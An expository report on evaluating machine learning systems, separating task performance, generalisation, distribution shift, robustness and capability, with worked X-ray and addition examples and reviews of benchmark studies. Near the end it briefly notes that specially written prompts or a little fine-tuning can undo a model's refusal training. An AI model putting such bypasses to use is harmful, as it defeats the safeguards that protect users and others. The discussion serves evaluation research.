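# Distinguishing capability, generalisation and robustness in evaluating machine learning systems

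## Five properties that one test score can mix together

At least five properties can affect a machine learning system's test score: task performance (how well the system does its task), overfitting (how far it has fitted quirks of particular data), generalisation (how well it handles cases that were not in its training data), robustness (how steady its performance stays when conditions change) and adaptation (how much it improves with a little practice on something new). Researchers measure these properties differently, and they do not all use the terms in the same way.

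An invented example shows how much the five properties can differ. A company trains a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to label chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". All the training images come from one hospital. The company then measures accuracy, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly, on four occasions.

| Images | Accuracy | Change from the row above | Name of the difference |
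|---|---|---|---|
| Training images, first hospital | 99% | | |
| Unseen images, first hospital | 92% | −7 points | Generalisation gap |
| Unseen images, second hospital | 75% | −17 points | Loss under distribution shift |
| Unseen images, second hospital, after retraining on 50 local images | 88% | +13 points | Gain from adaptation |

Every row measures task performance, which is how well a system does on given tasks under stated conditions. For this classifier, the conditions are which images it is given and how sure it must be before it answers "pneumonia". For a language model, they include the prompt, the tools it may use, the number of attempts and the computing budget, and changing any of them can change the score.

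Accuracy makes the difference between training images and unseen ones look smaller than it is. The classifier misclassifies 1 in 100 training images and 8 in 100 unseen ones. At the second hospital it misclassifies 25 in 100, which falls to 12 after retraining. The table has no result for the retrained classifier at the first hospital, where nobody has tested it and it may have become worse.

### Training error, expected error and the gap between them

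Engineers usually split their data at random into three sets. They fit the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) to the training set. They use the validation set to compare versions of the model and to choose settings that fitting does not determine, such as when to stop training. They hold back the test set until the end to estimate how well the finished model will do on new data.

A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction. The simplest gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is the error rate. For a model $f$ and training examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct label, the training error is an average over the sample:

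$$R_{\text{emp}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i,f(x_i))$$

The expected error, or risk, is an average over the whole source $P$ from which the examples came:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(x,y,f(x))\big]$$

A chapter of an online textbook, Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, describes this second quantity as the error one would see on an infinite stream of further examples from the same distribution. $P$ is the training distribution. Nobody can compute $R$, because nobody has all of $P$, so engineers estimate it by the average loss on the test set. The generalisation gap is

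$$R(f)-R_{\text{emp}}(f)$$

and in the hospital case the estimate is 0.08 − 0.01 = 0.07. Public tests with a fixed list of questions raise the same distinction between a sample and its source. Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on the listed questions, and generalised accuracy is expected accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

The test average is a fair estimate of $R$ because the test images played no part in choosing $f$. The training average has the same formula but is not a fair estimate, because the fitting procedure chose $f$ to make the losses on the training images small. The test average also stops being fair if engineers repeatedly use the test set to compare versions and keep whichever scores best. Overfitting means fitting features of particular data that do not hold for new data, whether in training or through repeated use of a test.

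Another chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, *Generalization in Deep Learning*, calls a model overfitted when the gap between its training and test error is large. The gap is useful as a warning sign but is a poor measure of a model's quality. The chapter notes that modern neural networks are typically flexible enough to fit every training example, and once training error is near zero, the gap nearly equals the test error. A classifier that scores 60% on both training and unseen images has no gap but is too inaccurate for a hospital to use.

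In-distribution generalisation is good performance on unseen cases from the training distribution. The usual test assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one unchanging source (the "i.i.d." assumption, for independent and identically distributed). Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that, under this assumption, every correlation that held during training will appear again in the test, so the test score is a reasonable forecast. The forecast is limited because some of those correlations may not hold elsewhere. Suppose technicians at the first hospital clip a metal marker to the films of the sickest patients. A classifier that looks for the marker and ignores the lungs will do as well on that hospital's test set as it did in training, because the markers are there too.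 The 92% could come from this classifier or from one that examines the lungs.

### Three ways in which the second hospital can differ

Distribution shift is a difference between the data behind a system's training or testing and the data that it meets later. Data from a different source than the training data are out-of-distribution. The 17 lost points could come from several sorts of shift, and these call for different remedies. The probability of meeting an image $x$ with label $y$ factors in two ways:

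$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes while the distribution of labels given inputs, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. For example, a model trained at one hospital might be tested at another that has older patients or a scanner with lower contrast.

In a label shift, the frequency of the labels, $p(y)$, changes, while the distribution of images within each class, $p(x\mid y)$, stays the same. The University of Pennsylvania's *Distribution shift*, a set of lecture notes, derives it from the second factorisation. Label shift can lower accuracy considerably by itself. Suppose 10% of the images at the first hospital show pneumonia, and the classifier recognises 65% of those and correctly clears 95% of the healthy ones. Its accuracy is then 0.10 × 0.65 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 92%. If the second hospital is a specialist centre where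 two thirds of the images show pneumonia, and the classifier does as well as before on each kind of image, the different mix of patients alone lowers its accuracy to 0.667 × 0.65 + 0.333 × 0.95 = 75%.

In a concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels, $p(y\mid x)$, changes. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives as examples the diagnostic criteria for mental illness and the names for soft drinks in different regions of the United States. If the radiologists at the second hospital apply a stricter definition of pneumonia, the same image can have different correct labels at the two hospitals.

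In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of more than 400 papers on language processing, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) use "label shift" for a change in $p(y\mid x)$, which most others call concept shift. Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. They also point out that when the same input has contradictory labels in training and test, it is unclear which answer would count as good generalisation. If two hospitals label the same image differently, a model that knows only the image cannot be right in both. Telling the model which hospital the image comes from removes the contradiction and turns the concept shift into a covariate shift.

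### Capability as a summary over a family of tasks

A buyer is likely to ask whether the classifier can read chest X-rays. That question is about capability and covers images that nobody has tested, so none of the four accuracies is enough to answer it.

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines capability formally. A task $t$ has two parts, a probability distribution over items (questions, images, situations) and a judge that turns the model's output on an item into a score. Running the model $f$ on the task produces a distribution of scores. When the score is a loss, its mean is the task risk, $\mu_t(f)$. A task family $T$ is the set of all tasks that a claim is meant to cover. A capability is any summary of the model's behaviour that depends only on its score distributions across the tasks in $T$. Examples are the risk profile, which lists $\mu_t(f)$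 for every task, and the worst-case risk, which is the highest value (strictly, the supremum) of $\mu_t(f)$ in the family.

Their arithmetic example shows how these summaries differ. The family is addition, and each pair of whole numbers $(a,b)$ is a separate task, with a loss of 1 for a wrong sum. A model that adds billions of pairs correctly and always fails on one has a risk profile of almost all zeros but a worst-case risk of 1, the highest possible. If the family for the X-ray classifier is the two hospitals, its risk profile before retraining is 0.08 and 0.25, its worst-case risk is 0.25, and its plain average is 0.165. A third hospital would add an entry to the profile and could change the worst-case risk and the average. The claim "it can read chest X-rays" is therefore definite only once a family and a summary are specified. Wu and colleagues prove that, for some families, no feasible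 number of tests can settle such a claim.

The definition treats the model as fixed, which suits a classifier better than a language model. A language model with a vague prompt and the same model with a clear prompt and a calculator will produce different score distributions, so under the formalism they are two systems. But people who ask what a model can do usually mean what it can do given a fair chance. From here on, capability means what a system can do across a task family, inferred from its performance under those conditions. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, extra attempts or further training that evaluators use to give the system that chance. A low score is therefore weak evidence of incapability until evaluators have seriously tried elicitation.

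### Robustness and adaptation

To call the classifier "not robust" because it lost 17 points is also to leave things out. Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote, two philosophers who work on machine learning, have proposed a definition with four parts. The target is the thing that should stay stable, here accuracy. The modifier is the thing that changes, here the source of the images. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, such as any hospital in the region with a digital scanner. The tolerance is how much movement in the target one will accept. The target is robust to the modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance:

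$$d\big(T,\;T_{do(M=m)}\big)\le\alpha\quad\text{for all } m \text{ in the domain}$$

Here $T$ is the target (not the task family above), $M$ is the modifier, $d$ is a measure of distance and $\alpha$ is the tolerance. The $do$ notation, from the study of causation, means actively setting the modifier to $m$.

The X-ray classifier fails at the second hospital if the tolerance is 5 points but passes if it is 20. Freiesleben and Grote say the right tolerance depends on the application. A tool that supports clinical decisions needs a tighter tolerance than a filter for emails from fraudulent publishers. The choice of domain matters just as much, because a robust model must stay within the tolerance under every change in the domain, however unlikely, and failing at a single hospital is enough to violate that condition. The domain has to be limited, because every model will fail on some distribution.

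Robustness can refer to the stability of a model's accuracy, of a single prediction when an irrelevant detail changes, or of the explanation that accompanies a prediction. Researchers who compare many models also use a related quantity, effective robustness, which is the difference between a model's accuracy on shifted data and the accuracy expected from its performance on ordinary test data.

Adaptation is improvement on a new task with limited examples, instruction or practice. The 13-point gain at the second hospital is hard to interpret without knowing that the classifier started at 75% and was retrained on 50 local images. The 88% must also be measured on other images from that hospital. Even then, the cause of the gain is uncertain. If label shift caused the original drop, retraining may only have made the classifier predict pneumonia more often because it is common there. Retraining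 changes the weights, but language models can also improve from examples or experience in their input without any change to the weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

### A dispute over the words

Freiesleben and Grote treat robustness as a separate concept from generalisation. Hupkes and colleagues sort generalisation tests along five axes, one of which is the type of generalisation, and they class robustness as one of six types. The others are generalisation across tasks, languages and domains, and two types that concern the structure of language. A third group has recently gone further and equated generalisation with stability.

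The case for the classification by Hupkes and colleagues rests on why models fail. They cite work on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models could often answer correctly after reading only the second sentence, because the crowdworkers who wrote the examples tended to use words like "not" in contradictions. A model that relies on such cues does well on a random test split but poorly on a dataset written by other people. On this view, the model learned a regularity of one dataset rather than the task, and its fragility is a failure to generalise from that dataset to the intended task.

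Freiesleben and Grote reply, in effect, that this conflates in-distribution generalisation, which assumes that conditions stay the same, with robustness, which concerns what happens when they change. They reject "out-of-distribution generalisation" as a name for robustness because the phrase does not specify which distribution the model should reach or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. It also applies only to performance, whereas predictions and explanations can be robust too. They do hold that robustness presupposes in-distribution generalisation, but this is a condition on when the analysis is worth doing and is not part of the formula. A classifier that guesses by coin toss therefore satisfies the inequality, because it scores about 50% at every hospital.

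Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, define generalisation in language models as consistent behaviour when the same request comes in different forms. They rightly distrust averages, which can hide inconsistency. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two wordings and gets 80 right each time. The 20 failures may be the same questions both times, or they may be entirely different, in which case 40 answers changed between right and wrong while the score stayed the same.

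Their experiment tested eleven models on 16 prompts from each of six question sets. They altered each prompt in ways meant to keep its meaning: more or less polite, with stray spaces or punctuation, longer or shorter, as a question or as a command. They then compared each answer with the answer to the original prompt, on scales where 0 means no change. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was less stable than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash when measured by word overlap (0.41 against 0.31), but more stable when measured by similarity of meaning (0.056 against 0.105). Omar and colleagues concede that the word-overlap measure may be picking up harmless paraphrase, so its larger figures are probably less important. Among the open models, larger versions were no more stable than smaller ones on most measures.

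This is useful evidence that averages conceal changes in behaviour. It is clearly flawed as a definition of generalisation, because the stability score doesn't measure whether answers are true. A model that replied "Paris" to every prompt would get a perfect score of zero. Omar and colleagues seem to accept this in their discussion, where they call high benchmark performance necessary but not sufficient, a more modest position than the one in their title.

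This report uses definitions close to those of Freiesleben and Grote from here on. Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data, and the report always states whether those cases are in-distribution or out-of-distribution. Robustness means that a stated quantity, usually performance, stays within a stated tolerance under a stated range of changes. By this definition, Omar and colleagues measure the robustness of a model's answers to rewording. The report uses these definitions because they separate how well a model performs from how much its performance changes. Suppose classifier A falls from 95% to 80% between the hospitals, and classifier B falls from 78% to 76%. With a tolerance of 5 points, only B is robust, but the second hospital should prefer A because it is more accurate there. The definitions leave some overlap, since the 75% in the table measures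 out-of-distribution generalisation and is also half of the evidence about robustness.

### Why language models blur the line between training and test

Nobody outside the developer could fill in the hospital table for a typical commercial language model, and even the developer would have trouble. The 99% in the top row has no clear counterpart, because there is often no training accuracy on the same task to subtract from. The model is first trained to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, while the test may be a law exam or a programming job. Developers also use several sets of training data, with broad text for the first stage (pretraining) and smaller, more selective sets for later stages (fine-tuning). Hupkes and colleagues observe that researchers who do the fine-tuning themselves can at least check how their own data relate to the test, even when they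 don't control the pretraining text, but that few studies do so.

The second row requires unseen cases, and outsiders can seldom confirm that a case is unseen. *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy* (2025) notes that the exact training splits are unknown even for most models with public weights. It also cites a projection that developers will have used all public human text by some point between 2026 and 2032, which would leave little unseen material for new tests. Psychologists test whether children have learned a grammar rule by asking for the plural of an invented noun such as "wug", but Hupkes and colleagues point out that no one can confirm that such a word was absent from a language model's training text.

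Sculley and colleagues see a problem beyond missing records. They argue that the space of possible texts is so large that asking whether two sets of prompts come from the same distribution may not mean much. They would drop the i.i.d. standard for generative models and ask for "novelty-based generalization", which means success on problems that are not too similar to anything the system has encountered before. This is closer to what people want to know about a model that supposedly reasons, but it leaves "too similar" undefined, and checking it requires knowledge of the training data that evaluators lack. For language models, "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" are therefore often judgements of degree, based on a guess about what the developer collected.

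Contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close copies of them in the training data, distorts comparisons between models, and so does milder exposure. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt compares this to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed and a better one has not. He proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before the test, so that all have the same preparation. This can make a ranking fairer, but it requires permission to fine-tune the models, and the scores describe the fine-tuned models rather than the versions most people use.

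## Stating the claim before choosing a test

Claims such as "the model can do arithmetic" or "it can read chest X-rays" are too vague to test until someone specifies a family of tasks and how to summarise performance across them. An evaluator who specifies these only after seeing that a model adds well but fails at long division can choose whichever meaning of the claim suits them.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, offers guidance for outside evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends that before choosing a benchmark (a set of questions with a scoring rule), evaluators first decide why they are running an evaluation, then define what they want to measure, then consider whether a given test would measure it.

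The definition takes the most work. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a small language model on written sums of two numbers below 1,000 and wants to know whether the model can add larger numbers.

| What to specify | The company's claim |
|---|---|
| Task family | Adding two whole numbers below 1,000,000, with every pair equally likely |
| Conditions | One fixed prompt, one attempt, no calculator |
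| Reference data | The fine-tuning set of sums below 1,000 |
| Changes to tolerate | Any of 20 other phrasings of the question, with a loss of at most 2 points |
| Average or worst case | Average accuracy of at least 95% |

Test results could now show the claim to be false. They could not do that for "the model can do arithmetic".

The words "every pair equally likely" mean that 81% of the questions will contain two six-digit numbers and only one in a million will contain two numbers below 1,000. This mix suits a claim about generalisation beyond the fine-tuning data, but the score would be a poor guide for a shop that adds up small receipts.

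A ready-made test has its own task family, which may not be the intended one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's AIME score would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

Evaluators also tend to leave out the conditions of their tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the reports lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the temperature (how random the model's choice of words is).

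### How often benchmark designers define what they measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed how designers of language model benchmarks deal with it. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering what it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its designers made.

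The designers had defined the phenomenon for 78.2% of the benchmarks, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Designers offered evidence of construct validity for 53.4% of the benchmarks and reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for 16.0%.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Two reviewers independently coded each of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts will differ on whether a definition is "contested", for example. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

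A clear definition can still fail to support the claims people later make about a score. Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that its designers presented as a probe of informal reasoning. Solving the problems takes reading comprehension, logic and arithmetic, and a wrong answer doesn't show which of them failed. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but are more doubtful when people extend the result to logical reasoning. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a blog post from the US standards institute NIST, that people frequently make the same leap from "accuracy at answering math problems" to "mathematical reasoning".

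Benchmarks labelled "reasoning" and "knowledge" may not measure different things. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how 48 of the benchmarks ranked the models. The rankings agreed about as well between a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark as between two benchmarks with the same label. If the labels referred to different abilities, benchmarks with the same label should agree more. The scoring method (multiple choice, exact match, or another language model as judge) predicted agreement better than the concept being tested did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 respectively.

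One of their cases is BBQ, a test of social bias. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased or may reason badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

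Desai and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the result on reasoning and knowledge. If some models are better than others at nearly everything, rankings will agree even between tests of separate abilities. The study shows that a benchmark's label is weak evidence of what the benchmark measures, but not that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing.

### Three theories of what a score means

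Even a well-defined test produces only a list of right and wrong answers. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that inferring capability from these answers requires a theory of what capability is, and that most evaluators rely on one without stating it. They take their candidate theories from psychometrics, the study of mental tests.

The usual theory is that capability is the average score. In classical test theory, the result $\phi_i$ on question $i$ is a true value plus random error:

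$$\phi_i=\theta_i+\epsilon_i$$

Capability is the mean of the $\theta_i$, and every question counts equally.

Item response theory instead treats capability as a hidden quantity, $\theta$, that makes right answers more or less likely:

$$\Pr(\phi_i=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}$$

Here $b_i$ is the question's difficulty and $a_i$ is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. With $a_i=1$, a model of ability 1 answers 73% of questions of difficulty 0 correctly, but only 27% of questions of difficulty 2. A model that scores 73% on the harder questions has an ability of 3. Two models with the same total on the same questions can also get different ability estimates, but only if their errors fall on questions that differ in discrimination.

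Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single number with a list of skills, each of which the system being evaluated has or lacks. The evaluator specifies which skills each question requires. In one common version, a system with all the required skills answers correctly except for an occasional slip, and a system missing one or more of them answers correctly only by guessing.

Suppose half the questions in a multiple-choice test need only addition and the other half, such as 3 + 4 − 1, also need subtraction. A model that has mastered only addition, and has a 5% chance of slipping on the first half and a 25% chance of guessing right on the second, will score 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 60% on average. If we define capability as the average score, the model is 60% capable at arithmetic. Treating capability as a set of skills instead tells us that the model can add but cannot subtract, which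 is far more useful to a buyer who only needs addition. But we can reach that conclusion only if the evaluator has correctly identified the skills each question needs.

### One set of answers, several conclusions

All these theories treat errors as random once ability is accounted for. Jo and Wilson point out that language models violate this assumption, because the wording of a question can push the score up or down systematically. They add a term for it:

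$$\phi_i=\theta_i+s(x_i)+\epsilon_i$$

where $s(x_i)$ is the effect of the particular wording $x_i$. If the effects average to zero over all the natural ways of asking the question, an evaluator can remove them by asking in many ways. Most benchmarks have one wording per question, often from the same few writers, so the effects may all push in one direction.

To see how much this matters, Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models: Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion weights, Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion, and Gemma with 1 and 4 billion. Four of the eight tasks came from LMEntry, a collection of simple word puzzles, such as deciding which of two words has more letters, and had 500 questions each. The other four came from BIG-Bench Hard, had 146 to 250 questions each, and covered judgements about causes, film recommendations, invalid arguments and sarcasm. For each question, the researchers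 drew 20 rewordings at random from about 150 that human annotators had checked. They also asked each model the original question 20 times to average out the randomness in its answers.

Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over rewordings by up to 15 points in either direction. On the rhyming task, the larger Llama scored below its average with the original wording, while the largest Qwen and Gemma scored above theirs. On the questions about causes, the middle-sized Qwen beat the largest one and the small Gemma beat the larger one with the original wording, but averaging over rewordings reversed both results. That task has only 146 questions, so chance may have contributed to the original order. In a smaller trial with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the differences were mostly below 8 points for film recommendations and somewhat larger for graduate-level science questions.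 Newer models may be less sensitive to wording.

The researchers then interpreted the answers to the reworded questions under each theory. Average score and latent ability ranked the models in much the same order, but gave different results for how good a model was at different tasks. The middle-sized Qwen was as accurate at spotting sarcasm as at saying whether any of five words belonged to a category, but its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm because the category questions were harder. The difficulty estimates came from the answers of these same seven models, so a different set of models could change them.

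The skill-based theories gave different explanations for why models failed. Most of the models did poorly at recommending films, which the simpler skills model could explain only by a low score for social reasoning. Jo and Wilson also fitted a Bayesian network, in which some skills depend on others, and added world knowledge as a skill. In the network, missing knowledge accounted for much of the poor performance, and scores for social reasoning were markedly higher. A developer who believed the first analysis would look for training data about people, while one who believed the second might add facts about films. The models' answers alone cannot settle which analysis is right, because Jo and Wilson drew up the map of skills themselves and describe it as one simple choice among many.

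Some engineers would reply that a benchmark is only a quick tool for comparing versions of a model, so a plain average is good enough. Jo and Wilson accept this use, but note that people often reuse the scores later as evidence of general progress or safety. Their objection seems right, though it does not make the richer theories better in general. The average is the natural choice for the company's claim about sums, because that claim is about a rate over a stated family. A claim that the model "understands carrying" would need a theory of skills.

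### A form for claims about generalisation

The company's claim is partly about generalisation, so the relation between the fine-tuning data and the test needs a more detailed description than "reference data". Hupkes and colleagues offer their five axes as a card for researchers to include in their papers, and the axes work well as a template for this description.

| Axis | Options | The company's test |
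|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical use; comparison with human cognition; whether the model learned the intended task ("intrinsic"); fairness | Intrinsic: did it learn addition, or a pattern that works only on short sums? |
| Type of generalisation | Compositional; structural; across tasks, languages or domains; robustness | Compositional: long sums recombine the steps of short ones |
| Type of shift | Covariate; concept; both at once; several shifts; assumed | Covariate: the numbers are longer, but the rule for the right answer is the same |
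| Source of the shift | Natural differences between datasets; a deliberate split of natural data; generated data on one side; all data generated | All data generated |
| Place in the pipeline | Training to test; fine-tuning to its test; pretraining to further training; pretraining to test; several places | Fine-tuning to its test |

"Compositional" means recombining familiar elements to handle new inputs, while "structural" concerns grammatical form. An "assumed" shift is one that researchers take for granted without checking how the test data relate to the training data.

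Filling in the last row exposes a weakness in the company's plan. The pretraining text may already have contained many six-digit sums, in which case success would not show that the model had generalised from the short ones. If the company skipped fine-tuning and tested a commercial model directly, the last row would read "pretraining to test" and the shift would probably be assumed.

That combination has become more common. Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 experiments and found that the share with assumed shifts rose in the last few years their review covered, mostly in tests that went straight from pretraining to evaluation. They also found that more than 20% of the studies with a practical motivation used artificially split or fully generated data, which may reveal little about practical use. The company would make the same mistake if it used its random sums to decide whether the model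 can process real invoices.

### How many questions a claim about averages needs

Keller and colleagues list as an open question how evaluators can separate average reliability from best-case or worst-case performance. Wu and colleagues answer part of it with theorems that show how differently the evidence behaves in the two cases.

For an average, a standard result called Hoeffding's bound gives a safe number of questions. Let $p$ be the model's accuracy over the whole family and $\hat p$ its accuracy on $n$ questions that the evaluator draws independently at random. Then

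$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

A margin of 3 points at 95% confidence means $\varepsilon=0.03$ and a right-hand side of 0.05, which gives $n=\ln(40)/0.0018$, or about 2,050 questions. This number doesn't depend on the size of the family or how the model works. If the company's model scores 98% on 2,050 random sums, the company can state with 95% confidence that the model's accuracy over all trillion pairs is at least 95%. The bound is conservative when accuracy is high. At 98%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.6 points.

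If the claim covers ten unrelated kinds of arithmetic, the evaluator may want all ten estimates to be within 3 points at once, still with 95% confidence. Dividing the 5% risk of error equally among them allows 0.5% for each, which requires $\ln(400)/0.0018$, or about 3,330 questions per kind and 33,300 in all. Wu and colleagues prove that no procedure avoids this growth. When $m$ settings are unrelated, the number of questions must rise in proportion to $m/\varepsilon^2$, even if the evaluator only wants the error rate in the worst setting.

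When settings overlap, testing them all takes fewer questions. Suppose the ten settings share one pool of questions, and each uses a different half of it. The evaluator can draw from the whole pool and, for each setting, count the questions in its half twice and ignore the others. Weighted results range from 0 to 2 rather than 0 to 1, so Hoeffding's bound requires four times as many questions as for a single setting, about 13,300, but the same questions cover all ten settings. With a hundred such settings, the total rises to about 18,400, compared with 461,000 if each setting is tested separately.

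Wu and colleagues measure overlap in general by how well one shared source $q$ can stand in for all the settings $p_1,\dots,p_m$:

$$V=\min_q\max_i\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\left[\left(\frac{p_i(z)}{q(z)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

They show that $(1+V)\log(m/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ questions are enough, up to a constant factor, where $\delta$ is the permitted risk of error. In the shared pool, $V$ is at most 1. The method requires the evaluator to know how likely each question is in each setting, which is easy for generated sums but hard for, say, users' requests to a chatbot.

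All these numbers are based on the assumption that the questions were drawn at random from the family in the claim. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used random sampling even in part. For the rest, this kind of calculation can at best give a margin of error for similar questions from the same makers, and inferring generalised accuracy from benchmark accuracy requires judgement.

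### Why testing cannot certify a rule

"Correct on every sum" is a much harder claim to support than "correct on 95% of sums". Whole numbers below about 4.3 billion, the range that fits in 32 bits, form about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs. Suppose one model adds every pair correctly, and another is wrong only on one block of 4.6 billion neighbouring pairs, placed at random in the list.

An evaluator who asks a billion questions has at most a 25% chance of hitting the block. If none of the questions hits it, both models answer them all correctly and the evaluator cannot tell the models apart. Choosing each question based on earlier answers does not help, because a run of right answers gives no clue about where the errors are.

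Wu and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. For inputs of $n$ bits, an evaluator who asks $T$ questions cannot reliably estimate the number of wrong answers to within $M$ if

$$T\,(2M+1)\le 2^{\,n-2}$$

"Reliably" here means with a probability of at least two thirds for every model in the class. The theorem covers black-box testing, in which the evaluator sees only the model's answers. It applies even if the evaluator knows that the model is a fairly small logical circuit, because such a circuit needs only two comparisons, one for each end of the block, to hide the errors. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but have not proved them. Trained networks probably seldom fail in such a hidden pattern. An evaluator who focuses on inputs likely to cause trouble, such as sums with many carries, may well find real errors, but black-box tests still cannot establish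 that none remain.

The same billion questions are excellent evidence about average accuracy if the evaluator draws them at random. If every answer is right, the error rate is below about 3 in a billion with 95% confidence. In a family this large, an error rate at that limit would still mean about 55 billion wrong sums.

To certify that a model follows the rule, an evaluator needs some fact that connects the questions asked with those left out. Wu and colleagues use parity functions as an example. These functions indicate whether the number of 1s in certain positions of the input is odd, and any two different ones disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the evaluator already knows that the model computes some parity function, a model that computes the wrong one has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random questions. They leave open which properties of real models could provide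 such a connection.

The company has two options that are more practical. It can narrow the claim to sums of two numbers below 1,000 and test all million pairs, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same question. Or it can change the system so that ordinary code passes every sum to a calculator program, and check that code instead of sampling the system's answers.

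## Measuring performance on the task as given

Suppose the company with the addition model gives it 100 sums. The model gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and for the other 30 it replies that it needs a calculator. Its score is 60%, but a different prompt might have prevented most of the refusals. The 60% therefore measures the model's performance with that prompt, one attempt per sum and no tools.

What counts as "the model" is partly a matter of choice. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), describes the core of a language model as a function that takes a list of tokens (words or parts of words) and scores every possible next token. Before anyone can ask it a question, engineers must add a tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, and a procedure for choosing tokens from the scores. Commercial developers often add hidden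 instructions, content filters and tools. Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model and call everything else background conditions.

They accept that this boundary is largely a convention, and someone who buys access to a chatbot may reasonably draw it around the whole product. A model behind a perfect filter could still be able to write malware, even though no customer could get malware from the product.

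Background conditions can greatly affect a model's performance. Harding and Sharadin cite experiments in which models did better after evaluators put solved examples in the prompt, asked for reasoning before the answer, or merely changed how the tokeniser split up abstract puzzles. The test setup also changes scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test for agents. If answer length is capped, a good solution can fail because the model reaches the cap before it finishes.

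### When a failure is evidence of incapability

A model that fails under one set of conditions may succeed under fairer ones, so the failure is only weak evidence that it lacks the capability. Failing a single question is even weaker evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that the cause may be an unlucky random choice of words, an ambiguous question or a scoring program that misread the answer.

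Refusal is a common reason models fail tasks under ordinary conditions. Developers use human feedback to train models to decline harmful requests, but users can bypass this training with specially written prompts or undo it with a little further training. Harding and Sharadin conclude that refusal training mostly changes whether a model attempts a task, not whether it would succeed if it tried.

Fine-tuning can therefore be a form of elicitation. If a model succeeds after a tiny amount of fine-tuning compared with its original training, they treat this as indirect evidence that it already had the ability. The company might fine-tune its model on 50 sums to stop it asking for a calculator. If the model needed a million sums, it would more likely have learned to add during the fine-tuning.

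### Capability as success when the model tries

One drawback of searching for conditions under which a model succeeds is that some conditions give the answer away. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs the correct answer without adding the numbers.

Their solution adapts the old idea that a person can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. On this account, a model has a capability if there are background conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". A model tries to add if addition explains its output better than any alternative, such as copying a number from the prompt. This definition doesn't refer to a will or feelings.

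They propose a behavioural test for this. The output should change when the evaluator makes a change that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same when the evaluator makes one that doesn't, such as replacing "23 + 34" with "the sum of 23 and 34". The model that repeats 57 fails the first check. The evaluator discards outputs that fail either check and calculates the success rate on the rest. If the company discards only the 30 refusals, its model has succeeded on 60 of 70 attempts, or 86%.

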